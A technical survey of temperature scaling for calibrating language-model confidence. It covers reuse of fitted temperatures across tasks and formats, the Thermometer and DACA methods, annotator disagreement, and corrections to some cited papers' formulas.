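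More groups also mean fewer labels for each. With 100 law questions and a true accuracy of 60%, measured accuracy could easily be 55% or 65%, giving fitted temperatures of 14.7 or 4.8. The resulting confidences differ by only ten points, so for groups near chance accuracy, the spread in temperature overstates the uncertainty in the correction. Comparing the fits on separate questions, as in the Turkish study, shows whether the extra temperatures are worth keeping.

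Groups can also overlap. A yes/no question about medicine belongs to one group by subject and another by type, and the two groups may need different temperatures. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter goal called multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. If the list gave every question its own group, only the true probability for each question would meet this goal. The list must therefore be limited to groups that matter for the use at hand and are large enough for calibration to be measured.

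### When scaling changes the order of questions

In their 2026 paper, Kumaran and colleagues write that temperature scaling preserves the order of confidence values across questions, and therefore the AUROC. This common claim is true for two options but not always for more. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) derives the reason by writing the top option's probability in terms of how far each rival is behind it:

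$$\hat{P}_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)/T}}.$$

When a question has two options, confidence depends on a single logit gap, so the question with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. With more options, confidence depends on the gaps between the top option and each of the others. Temperature changes the relative weight of these gaps, so it can change which of two questions has the higher confidence.

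| Option logits | Top probability, $T = 1$ | Top probability, $T = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 71% | 35% |
| 1, 0.2, −10, −10 | 69% | 51% |

The first question has three moderately distant rival answers, which all gain probability as the temperature rises. The second has one close rival, and the other two are so far behind that they gain much less. The two questions switch order by confidence at a temperature of about 1.09. Accuracy doesn't change, but a system that answers only the questions it is most confident about could select different ones.

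Scaling reorders any pair of inputs whose confidence ranking at $T = 1$ differs from their ranking at the final temperature. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* argues that such reordering matters for only a vanishingly small subset of inputs, but its condition describes only pairs that are exactly tied at the final temperature. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes in which the order differs at temperatures of 0.3, 1 and 3. Constructed examples don't show how often reordering happens on real questions. Kumaran and colleagues fitted temperatures between 4.1 and 29.3 to four-option questions, so reordering could have occurred there. They calculated the AUROC after scaling, so their figures are valid for the scaled confidence, but the AUROC before scaling may have been different.

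If the order has to stay fixed, the log-odds formula from the previous section can be applied to the top probability alone. At $T = 4$, the two questions above would then have confidences of 55.6% and 55.0%, in their original order. However, the formula cannot lower a confidence from above 50% to below it, which may be necessary with four options.

### When annotators disagree

Unlike the questions discussed so far, some have no single correct answer, such as whether one sentence implies another or whether a reply is rude. Datasets often record only the majority's choice, so the temperature is fitted without information about how much people disagreed.

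Suppose 70% of annotators choose A on each of a group of two-option questions, and the model gives A 90% confidence every time. With majority labels, A is always correct, so fitting lowers the temperature and pushes confidence towards 100%. If the confidence should instead predict a randomly chosen annotator's answer, it should be 70%, which requires a temperature of 2.59. The right temperature therefore depends on whether the confidence is meant to predict the majority label or an individual annotator's answer.

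In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared fitting the temperature to the annotators' majority label with fitting it to their full distribution of labels, in nine combinations of model and dataset. One dataset had about 51 labels per image, and the other had 100 judgements per pair of sentences on whether the first implies the second. Fitting to the full distribution gave a higher temperature in every case, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Fitting to the majority label gave worse Brier scores against the full distribution, by 0.002 to 0.003 for images and 0.045 to 0.134 for language.

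The design makes the size of these differences hard to interpret. Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature by NLL on a separate validation set, but fitted the other by Brier score, which was also the evaluation measure, on half of the annotated test set. This gave the second temperature an advantage. On one of the two language splits, the models also chose the right answer from three options only 50% to 53% of the time. The models were versions of BERT with 66 to 340 million parameters and no preference tuning, so the results are not a basis for predicting the effect in a modern chat model.

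Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, made a closer comparison by using the same type of loss to fit to majority labels and to the annotators' distribution. For an image classifier, majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and the annotators' distribution gave 3.18. They also built a small artificial dataset where one cluster of points had a 70/30 split between two labels. Fitting to majority labels there gave a temperature of 0.62. This lowered the ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the true split.

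Tao and colleagues found that, on all their benchmarks, fitting to one randomly chosen annotation per example worked as well as fitting to the annotators' full distribution. In the example above, random annotations would mark A as correct on about 70% of the questions, which is enough to find the right temperature. A team that already has several annotations per question can therefore draw one at random instead of taking a majority vote, and use the ordinary fitting procedure unchanged.

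## Using a fitted temperature on a task it was not fitted on

Fitting a temperature requires labelled questions, which many tasks lack. The simplest solution is to reuse a temperature from another task. If the new task differs only in subject, a reused temperature typically gives between half and three quarters of the improvement that one fitted on the new task would give. Reuse is less dependable when the number of options or the form of the answer changes. A temperature fitted on ordinary instruction text can make a model's exam answers more overconfident.

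### New subjects in the same format

In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) tested how well a fitted temperature works on a new task, using the preference-tuned model LLaMA-2-Chat 7B. For each of MMLU's 57 subjects, they fitted a single temperature on the other 56 and measured the ECE on the subject left out, then averaged the results across subjects. They did the same with 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench.

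For free-form answers, they fitted the temperature on six reading-comprehension datasets and tested it on six others. They measured confidence by asking the model whether its own answer was correct, yes or no. They also ran the multiple-choice tests on FLAN-T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter Google model with instruction tuning but no preference training.

| Model and test | ECE at $T = 1$ | Temperature from other tasks | Temperature from the same task |
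|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.062 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, free-form | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.043 |

On MMLU, the reused temperature reduced LLaMA-2-Chat's ECE by 71% as much as each subject's own temperature did. Across the five rows, this share ranges from 48% to 77%. The shares are higher for NLL, between 75% and 91%. On MMLU, the NLL fell from 1.760 to 1.253 with the reused temperature and to 1.205 with the subject's own. But the NLL is fairly flat near its minimum, so it understates the harm from a slightly wrong temperature.

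The last column is a best case because Shen and colleagues fitted its temperatures on the test labels. Some of the remaining error is noise, because chance inflates the ECE of small test sets. It is therefore hard to tell from the table how much worse a reused temperature is than one fitted on the task. The averages also don't show whether reusing a temperature made calibration worse on some subjects.

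These results are consistent with the idea that preference training raises a model's probabilities to the same power in every subject, since a temperature fitted on one subject should then work on others. But a fitted temperature also transferred for FLAN-T5-XL, which had no preference training, so this can't be the whole explanation. The LLaMA-2-Chat figures are now mainly of historical interest because current models go through more stages of training.

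Fitting on many subjects also makes reuse safer. In the earlier example, a temperature fitted only on history questions would leave confidence on law questions off by 35 points, and vice versa. Fitting on both leaves confidence off by 17.5 points on each subject. A mixture of subjects won't produce the best temperature for any one of them, but it avoids the largest errors.

### New formats

The BIG-bench tasks ranged from arithmetic to fact checking and had different numbers of options, but all used the same kind of lettered prompt. A single temperature worked reasonably well across them on average. Caution is still warranted, because the same temperature lowers confidence by different amounts depending on the number of options. The table shows this for a top option whose logit is 3 above each of the others.

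| Number of options | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 59.9% |
| 10 | 69.1% | 33.2% |

Confidence falls by 13.5 points with two options, 27 with four and 36 with ten. If training had doubled all the logits, each of these would be the right correction. But if the model is about 13 points overconfident in every format, a temperature that suits two options will make its confidence far too low with ten.

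Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found that different question formats can need opposite corrections. They tested Laya, the typed-decision model, on 1,065 synthetic questions labeled by another language model. Laya was 22 points overconfident on questions with 12 options and 5 points underconfident on those with three to five. Fitting one temperature for all the questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173.

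Part of Laya's overconfidence came from the temperatures stored in the released model, one for each question format. The stored value for questions with 11 or more options is 0.10. Laya's software raises this to a minimum of 0.5, which still sharpens the probabilities considerably. On the 12-option questions, average confidence was 94.7%, but accuracy was only 72.2%. Laya is a small model that doesn't generate text, so errors in chat models may differ in size, but a stored temperature always needs checking on new data.

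Free-form answers can need very different amounts of correction on different datasets. The table gives the error Lamb and colleagues found in semantic confidence before any fitting. They used ten sampled answers per question and a version of ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

| Dataset | Source of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | A passage in the prompt | 0.047 | 0.051 |
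| TriviaQA | The model's memory | 0.184 | 0.308 |
| Natural Questions | The model's memory | 0.356 | 0.487 |

Llama and Qwen had very little calibration error on SQuAD before scaling, and even temperatures fitted on SQuAD slightly raised it, to 0.049 for Llama and 0.058 for Qwen. A temperature strong enough to correct the error on Natural Questions would probably spoil the calibration on SQuAD. TriviaQA and Natural Questions use the same prompt format, yet their errors also differ greatly, so a shared format doesn't guarantee that a temperature fitted on one task will work on another.

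Lamb and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each model and dataset, and didn't test whether a temperature fitted on one dataset works on another. They argue that separate fitting should be normal practice, and compare it to a very light form of fine-tuning. Their argument is reasonable where labels exist, but the method can't be used on a task without them.

In the earlier table of recent models, Gemma 3 27B needed a temperature about twice as high for SimpleQA as for the latitude questions, which also suggests caution in reusing a temperature fitted on another task.

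### Fitting on ordinary instruction text

Instruction data is plentiful, so fitting a temperature on it and using the result everywhere would be convenient. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four preference-tuned models. They fitted one temperature on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with example responses, and another on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. They then tested both temperatures on other questions from those four collections.

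| Model | ECE at $T = 1$ | Exam-fitted $T$ | ECE | Alpaca-fitted $T$ | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

The exam-fitted temperature improved all four models, but the Alpaca-fitted temperature made Llama and Vicuna worse, by 7 and 4 points. These changes are too large to be noise, since the standard error of accuracy on at least 2,000 test questions was only about one point. For OLMo 2, the Alpaca-fitted temperature did almost as well as the exam-fitted one. For Mistral, it achieved only 22% of the possible improvement.

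The Alpaca temperature was too low for every model. For Llama and Vicuna it was below 1, so it made these already overconfident models more confident. If Llama assigns 80% to one option and 20% to another, the Alpaca temperature raises the 80% to 93%, while the exam temperature lowers it to 65%.

Jin and colleagues conclude that a temperature fitted in one domain doesn't generalise to others, but their results support a narrower claim. Moving from Alpaca to exam questions changes the subject, the format and the kind of token all at once, so the experiment can't show which change caused the failure. When Shen and colleagues changed only the subject, most of the benefit on MMLU remained. Each exam-fitted temperature also worked for four collections at once, although an overall ECE can hide errors within each collection.

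The same paper's free-form experiments could have provided a cleaner test. Jin and colleagues trained models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and tested them on TriviaQA, keeping the answer format fixed, but their results don't include temperature scaling.

Their alternative, CALM, fine-tunes the model to predict correct answers while adjusting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary to raise entropy on held-out inputs. When trained on Alpaca, CALM reduced the exam ECE to between 0.038 and 0.105 in the main run. However, it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6% and calibrated OLMo 2 less well than a temperature fitted on Alpaca did.

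### Which tokens the fit uses

The Alpaca temperatures may be low because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. A model needs only grammar to predict "of" after "the capital", but it has to know something to name the country that follows. If the fit weights every token equally, connecting words and predictable phrases will dominate it, and their calibration may differ from that of the tokens that carry an answer. This is an inference that Jin and colleagues didn't test.

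A simplified example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens at each position and always gives its first choice a probability of 95%. Connecting words make up 95% of the tokens, and the model gets 98% of them right. The other 5% carry the answer, and it gets 70% of those right. Overall accuracy is 96.6%, so the model looks slightly underconfident, and the temperature fitted on all tokens is 0.88. This raises confidence to 96.6% on every token, including the answer tokens. Fitting on the answer tokens alone would give a temperature of about 3.5 and lower their confidence to the correct 70%.

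Mattei and Loureiro also distinguish calibration for predicting the next token from calibration for answering questions, and a model can have one without the other. Lamb and colleagues fitted their temperatures on tokens too, but the tokens came from short reference answers with little connecting text, and the temperatures improved semantic calibration. That fits the explanation, though the fitting and test questions also came from the same dataset. Temperatures fitted on Alpaca were also a weak baseline in the work on token-adaptive temperatures, covered in a later section.

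Jin and colleagues fitted the temperature by minimising NLL over values between 0.1 and 10, using half of the calibration data. They don't specify which Alpaca tokens they scored, so it is unclear whether connecting words explain the low fitted temperatures. They mention a multiple-choice version of Alpaca, which they rejected for another method because the right answer was always A and the wrong options were trivial. If they used that version to fit the temperature, the low values would reflect very easy questions rather than connecting words.

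Two experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Exam answers as sentences.** Rewrite the exam answers as full sentences, then fit one temperature on all their tokens and another on only the tokens that carry the answer. The subject and the questions stay the same, so a large difference would show that the choice of tokens matters.
- **Selected Alpaca tokens.** Fit a temperature on only the names, numbers and other factual tokens in Alpaca responses. If connecting words are the problem, the result should be much closer to the exam-fitted temperature. If it stays low, the cause lies elsewhere, for instance in how easy the instructions are.

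### New prompts and model versions

The prompt can also change while the task stays the same. Kumar and colleagues asked their questions about cause and effect in five ways, from giving only the variable names to adding definitions, solved examples or a request for brief reasoning. No style gave the best calibration across all models and datasets. Similarly, the 2025 study *Influences on LLM Calibration* found that no method was consistently best across models, datasets and prompts.

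These findings show that calibration depends on the prompt, but they don't measure how much of a temperature's benefit remains when the prompt changes. Khan and Misri's tests with altered input text give a rough indication. Under the most damaging change they tried, corrections fitted on clean text still gave 63% of the benefit. Rewriting the instructions or adding a chat template could have a larger effect.

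A new version of a model can produce different probabilities even if its name barely changes. For example, a temperature fitted to the pre-DPO Tulu 3 checkpoint described earlier would not account for the ten points of calibration error that DPO added.

Evidence from other kinds of scores suggests that changing the model version can matter more than changing the prompt. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared the ratings that different models gave to papers submitted for peer review. Changing the instructions or system prompt moved the share of papers that a given model rated for acceptance by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. When the instructions mentioned an acceptance rate of about 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 only 12%. The test used 24 papers, and it is only an analogy for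 temperature scaling because a rating isn't a probability of being correct.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also found that when models score other models' outputs, the scores shift between versions by more than repeated runs of one version would explain. It tested a repair that scores a fixed set of reference items with the new version and refits the map from scores to decisions. For Qwen, this raised agreement with a complete rescoring from an F1 of 0.777 to 0.833. The map was more flexible than a temperature, but the same approach works for calibration if one keeps labelled questions to run through each new version.

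### Checking a temperature before reusing it

The following procedure estimates how well a temperature will work on a task without labels.

1. Collect labelled questions from several tasks in the target format. Use the same prompt, the same measure of confidence and a similar number of options.
2. Set aside one whole task, fit the temperature on the others, and test it on the task set aside. Repeat this for every task.
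3. For each task, compare the NLL, the Brier score, and average confidence minus accuracy at the fitted temperature with their values at $T = 1$.
4. If nearly all the tasks improve and none gets much worse, fit a final temperature on all of them.
5. Repeat the fit after any change to the model, the prompt or the chat template.

Setting aside whole tasks matters because a random split puts questions from every task in both halves, so it tests the temperature only on tasks it was fitted on. Khan and Misri tried both methods on 33 versions of Laya, using a separate temperature for each format. Refitting improved 31 of them with random splits but only 21 when whole datasets were set aside.

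The comparison with $T = 1$ guards against the kind of harm that the Alpaca temperature did to Llama and Vicuna. Vicuna's error was only 0.058, so a reused temperature could raise it by more than it could lower it. Giving each task equal weight in step 3 helps, because one large task can otherwise hide failures on several small ones. If the tasks that get worse have something in common, such as more options or a passage in the prompt, they probably need their own temperature.

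Even a few labels from the new task may be better than none. For the main version of Laya, the average ECE across formats was 0.143 before refitting and 0.099 with temperatures fitted on other datasets. Fitting on ten labelled questions per format, drawn from the same mix of datasets as the test, lowered it to 0.089. Laya got about 69% of the questions right, so a set of ten would almost always include an error. For a more accurate model, ten questions may contain no errors, and a temperature from other tasks is then the safer choice.

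## Finding a temperature for a task that has no labels

Even without labels, a team can run a model on questions from the new task and look for signs of how overconfident it will be. Thermometer, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a small network on labelled questions from other tasks to predict a temperature from the model's hidden states, the internal activations from which the model computes its logits. Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), which Luo and colleagues proposed in the 2025 paper that also measured the Tulu 3 checkpoints, needs no labels from any task. It compares the tuned model with a base model and picks the temperature that brings their probabilities closest together.

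### How Thermometer predicts a temperature

For each prompt, the network takes the hidden state from the language model's last layer and outputs a positive number, $t_n$. The task temperature is the average over the $N$ prompts:

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} t_n.$$

The hidden state of LLaMA-2-Chat 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The network passes it through three parallel branches, each reducing it to one number, and a final layer combines the three. The network has about 6.3 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as the language model, and adds roughly 0.5% to the running time.

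Shen and colleagues train the network on labelled questions from many tasks.

1. Run the language model once on all the questions and store the hidden states.
2. Pick a task at random and draw 128 of its questions.
3. Compute a temperature for each question with the network, and average the 128 values to get $\hat T$.
4. Compute the loss at $\hat T$ from the correct answers $y_n$ to the prompts $x_n$:

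$$-\sum_{n=1}^{128} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat T) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{B}\,\log p(\hat T).$$

5. Adjust the network's weights to lower this loss, leaving the language model unchanged.
6. Repeat from step 2, saving a copy of the network every 50 steps, and keep the copy that does best on held-out questions from the training tasks.

The first term of the loss is the total NLL of the batch. The second is a mild penalty on extreme temperatures, where $B$ is the number of batches in the training data and $\lambda$ is 0.01. Only the loss uses the correct answers. The network's sole input is the prompt's hidden state, so it can run on a task with no labels.

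The function $p(T)$ in the penalty is a prior, a distribution that gives some temperatures more weight before any data are seen. Shen and colleagues chose a Gamma distribution with shape 1.25 and scale 4, which is proportional to $T^{0.25}e^{-T/4}$. It peaks at $T = 1$, where the slope of its logarithm, $0.25/T - 0.25$, is zero. The peak is broad, with the density still at 86% of its maximum at $T = 2.5$ and 55% at $T = 5$, so the prior only slightly penalizes the temperatures that tuned models usually need.

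Strengthening the prior to $\lambda = 1$ worsened calibration, raising the average ECE on MMLU from 0.078 at the standard setting to 0.101. Removing the prior made training unstable. The correct sign to implement for this term is the one in the paper's algorithm, which the loss above follows. The paper's equation for the training objective has the opposite sign, which would reward temperatures that the prior makes improbable.

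### Why averaging, and over how many prompts

The average comes from treating each prompt as a noisy measurement of the task's temperature. Suppose prompt $n$ implies a normal distribution for $T$, centred on $t_n$ with a fixed variance $\epsilon$. Multiplying the $N$ densities adds their exponents, and completing the square gives

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(T-t_n)^2}{2\epsilon}\right) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{N(T-\bar t)^2}{2\epsilon}\right).$$

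The product is another normal distribution, centred on the average $\bar t$ with variance $\epsilon/N$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and the 1,533 questions in MMLU's professional law test, the distribution's standard deviation is 0.0026. Shen and colleagues therefore ignore the spread and use only the average.

This tiny spread isn't a margin of error for the temperature, because the researchers fixed $\epsilon$ in advance and the multiplication assumes that errors on different prompts are independent. If the network's output is too low for every legal prompt, adding more legal prompts won't correct it.

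Shen and colleagues also give a bound on how far the average of $N$ prompts can stray from the average over all possible prompts of the task. If the network's output never exceeds $C$ and has variance $V$ across prompts, then with probability at least $1 - 2/N^2$,

$$\bigl|\bar t - \mathbb{E}[t]\bigr| \le \frac{4}{3}\,C\,\frac{\ln N}{N} + 2\sqrt{\frac{V \ln N}{N}}.$$

The paper writes $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2 before the last square root, but the proof relies on Bernstein's inequality, which requires the 2 for this probability. If the outputs never exceed 4 and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is 0.33 for 100 prompts and 0.07 for 1,000. Multiplying this bound by the fastest rate at which calibration error can change with temperature gives a bound on the resulting loss of calibration. That step requires a smooth error measure, so it may fail for binned ECE, which can jump as the temperature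 changes.

The bound is cautious, since the ordinary standard error for 100 prompts in this example is 0.02. In practice, the number of prompts made little difference. On MMLU, the ECE was 0.081 when Shen and colleagues computed the temperature from one prompt at a time, 0.074 with 16 and 0.078 with 128, and these differences are within the margin of error of about 0.01. A few dozen unlabelled questions are probably enough. The bound doesn't address whether the network's average is the right temperature for the task.

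### Thermometer's results

Shen and colleagues tested Thermometer on the same older models and left-out tasks as the shared temperature in the previous section. The table shows Thermometer's ECE and how its ECE and NLL differ from those of the shared temperature.

| Model and test | ECE with Thermometer | ECE, difference from shared temperature | NLL, difference from shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
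| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.078 | −0.041 | −0.033 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 0.090 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, free-form | 0.065 | −0.006 | −0.005 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.080 | −0.013 | −0.006 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.078 | −0.043 | −0.057 |

On MMLU, Thermometer improved LLaMA-2-Chat's ECE by 92% as much as temperatures fitted on each subject's labels would have, and it improved calibration on all 57 subjects. Its predicted temperatures also tracked the fitted ones, so the model's hidden states contain information about how overconfident it is on a subject.

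On BIG-bench, the two approaches performed equally well for LLaMA-2-Chat, with margins of error of about 0.02. The variety of the tasks may partly explain this, since the 22 used to train the network may include nothing like the one left out. It can't be the whole explanation, because Thermometer had the lower ECE on 20 of the same 23 tasks for FLAN-T5-XL.

The advantage on free-form answers was also small, and the labels there were lenient. Shen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared any word with the reference answer. By that rule, "the king of France" would count as correct when the reference is "the queen of Spain". The model could therefore be considerably overconfident despite an ECE of 0.065 against these labels.

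Several further experiments on MMLU show what the method depends on:

- **Number of training tasks.** Calibration improved sharply as the number of training subjects rose from five to ten, and more slowly from there to 56.
- **Shape of the network.** A purely linear network had an ECE of 0.102. Networks with a nonlinear step all scored between 0.075 and 0.079, whatever their depth.
- **Size of the language model.** Temperatures predicted from the hidden states of LLaMA-2-Chat 7B also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions. A team could therefore run the small model on its prompts to find a temperature for the large one, provided that both went through similar training.
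- **Source of the training tasks.** A network trained on BIG-bench improved calibration on MMLU, and the reverse also held.
- **Number of labels available.** Fitting a temperature on labels from the new subject did worse than Thermometer until there were about 30 labels.

The last result describes only the new subject. Thermometer was trained on thousands of labelled questions from the other 56 subjects. It saves labelling for a team that will meet many new tasks, but a team with a single task and no labelled data from other tasks cannot train it.

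### A temperature for each question

The network already outputs a temperature for every prompt, so one could scale each question by its own temperature instead of the average. In 2023, Joy and colleagues proposed a temperature for each input, mainly for image classifiers. Their method learned from a single task and trained a second network to produce suitable features. Shen and colleagues adapted the idea by using Thermometer's output for each prompt without averaging. This improved calibration, but the task average was slightly but consistently better.

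One question isn't enough to determine a good temperature. If the model's top answer is right, the NLL is lowest as $T$ approaches zero, and if it is wrong, the best value is usually high and can be infinite. A network that predicts temperatures can only learn an average over questions with similar hidden states, and its output for any one prompt is quite noisy. Averaging its predictions over the task's prompts removes most of the noise.

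Averaging also removes real differences between questions. In the earlier example of a test that mixes history and law, the best temperatures were 1 for one subject and 7.26 for the other. A network might detect this difference from the prompts, but the average would give both subjects the same value. When a collection of prompts clearly contains different kinds of questions, it makes sense to sort them by kind and average within each. The token-adaptive methods in the next section predict a temperature at every position in the text.

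### Matching the base model

DACA uses the base model as a reference because base models are often better calibrated than the models tuned from them. For an unlabelled question, let $p_k$ be the base model's probability for option $k$ and $z_k$ the tuned model's logit. The goal is to find the temperature $T$ that minimises the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, where $q_k = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}/T)_k$ are the tuned model's scaled probabilities.

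This is ordinary temperature fitting with the base model's probabilities in place of the correct answer. With $b = 1/T$, the slope of the loss is

$$\ell'(b) = \sum_k q_k z_k - \sum_k p_k z_k,$$

which differs from the slope given earlier only in its last term. In the search code, the logit of the correct option becomes the average of the tuned logits under the base model's probabilities. The procedure has four steps.

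1. Run both models on unlabelled questions from the task and record the option probabilities.
2. Keep only the questions on which both models choose the same option.
3. Find the temperature with the lowest average KL divergence on those questions.
4. Use it for all of the tuned model's answers, including those where the models disagree.

After fitting, the base model is no longer needed.

If preference training had only raised the base model's probabilities to a common power, this procedure would recover that power exactly, and the two models would never disagree. Disagreements come from the part of the change that scaling can't reverse. In the earlier four-option example, where the base model gives A 50% and B 30%, the best match is at $T = 2.5$ when there is no such part. If tuning also adds 1 to the logit of option B, both models still choose A, and the best match rises only to 2.7. If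 it adds 3, the tuned model switches to B, and the best match rises to 4.6.

Disagreements between the models raise the temperature because the base model gives little probability to the tuned model's choice. Scaling can't change that choice, so it can only bring the two distributions closer by flattening the tuned one. This may make the tuned distribution far too flat, because the base model's 30% for B doesn't reflect anything the tuned model has learned since.

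Luo and colleagues support this with a proposition about the ideal case, in which the base model is perfectly calibrated and scaling makes the tuned model's average confidence equal to the base model's. The tuned model's average confidence then equals the base model's accuracy, when it should equal its own accuracy. The gap is the share of questions on which the models disagree, multiplied by the difference in their accuracy on those questions. The printed formula averages the difference over all questions, which counts the share twice. If the models disagree on 30% of questions, and the tuned model gets half of these right while the base model gets a quarter, the tuned model ends up 7.5 percentage points underconfident. Where tuning lowered accuracy, as it did for the short factual questions in *The Alignment Paradox*, matching the base model's average confidence would leave the tuned model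 overconfident.

### When the best temperature is infinite

According to a second proposition in the DACA paper, if the base model gives the tuned model's top choice a probability below $1/k$ on a question with $k$ options, the KL divergence for that question is lowest at an infinite temperature. This is true for two options, where the condition is met whenever the two models' top choices differ, but it can be false for three or more.

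| Option | Tuned logit | Base probability | Tuned probability at $T = 3.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 50.7% |
| B | 9.9 | 80% | 49.1% |
| C | −10 | 0% | 0.1% |
| D | −10 | 0% | 0.1% |

The tuned model chooses A, to which the base model gives 20%. Because this is below 25%, the proposition implies an infinite temperature, which would give each option 25%. But both models treat C and D as wrong, and an infinite temperature would give those two options half of the probability. The best match is at about $T = 3.1$. Replacing the zeros with the very small probabilities that a real softmax would produce hardly changes this.

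The correct condition follows from the slope at $b = 0$, where the scaled probabilities are all equal. There the slope is the plain average of the tuned logits minus their average under the base probabilities. Because the loss is convex, its minimum lies at a positive $b$, and so at a finite temperature, only if this slope is negative:

$$\sum_k p_k z_k > \frac{1}{k}\sum_k z_k.$$

In the example, the left side is 9.92 and the right side is −0.025. The proof in the DACA paper misses such cases because it assumes what it needed to show, that the divergence keeps falling as the temperature rises. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves the correct condition for any weighted set of questions. Only the weighted average of the difference between the two sides has to be positive, so a few questions that would send the temperature to infinity on their own raise the fitted temperature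 without making it infinite.

The practical argument for leaving out disagreements still holds after the correction. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on disagreements alone, it kept rising throughout the run, whereas fitting on agreements gave a moderate value. However, the corrected condition shows that a disagreement can carry useful information, such as the information about options C and D in the table.

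### DACA's results

The DACA paper compares the method with temperatures fitted on labelled questions from the same task.

| Model and test | ECE at $T = 1$ | DACA | Fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, MedMCQA | 19.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MedMCQA | 26.6% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MathQA | 15.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% |

On MMLU, DACA outperforms a method that uses labels, even though it uses none. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects on small validation sets, and so few labels make the fit unreliable. DACA replaces each right-or-wrong label with the base model's full set of probabilities, which is less noisy if the base model is good.

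The MMLU figures would also be high even for a perfectly calibrated model, because they average 57 separate ECEs, and chance inflates the ECE of a small test set. Across the 11 models for which the paper reports this test, the average ECE was between 8.3% and 9.7% after label fitting and between 7.8% and 9.9% after DACA. DACA had the lower ECE for four models and label fitting for seven, so it seems fair to call the result a tie.

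With DACA, the three Tulu 3 checkpoints described earlier had an ECE of 4.6% after SFT, 5.4% after DPO and 6.0% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. DACA therefore removed nearly all of the ten points of error that DPO had added.

For free-form answers, Luo and colleagues asked each model whether its answer was correct and matched its yes/no probabilities to those of a reference model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this reduced the ECE from 31.0% to 5.2% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 47.2% to 25.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Both runs used the 32B base model as the reference.

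Later papers reran DACA as a baseline for their own methods, so they had no incentive to tune it well. *SupportCal* tests it on the most models. DACA lowered the average ECE from 31.9% to 6.7% across 12 tuned models on MedMCQA, and from 26.4% to 7.8% across seven on MathQA. Some individual results were poor, such as 19.8% for Yi-1.5-9B on MathQA. Averaging each model's probabilities over different orders of the options did about as well as DACA on MathQA, with an average ECE of 7.5%, and didn't require a base model.

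In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote the DACA paper, tested three models on MMLU. Their own method, Dual-Align, also fits a single temperature, but uses the models' intermediate layers as well as their final probabilities.

| Model | ECE at $T = 1$ | DACA | Dual-Align | Fitted on labels |
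|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

DACA was clearly worse than label fitting for all three, and for Gemma-3-27B it removed less than a third of the error. But in *SupportCal*, DACA reduced Gemma-3-27B's error on MedMCQA from 30.1% to 3.9%, so the model alone doesn't explain the failure. The setup also matters. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran DACA on Llama-3.1-8B and MMLU from almost the same starting error, 10.7%, and ended at 4.7% instead of 7.8%.

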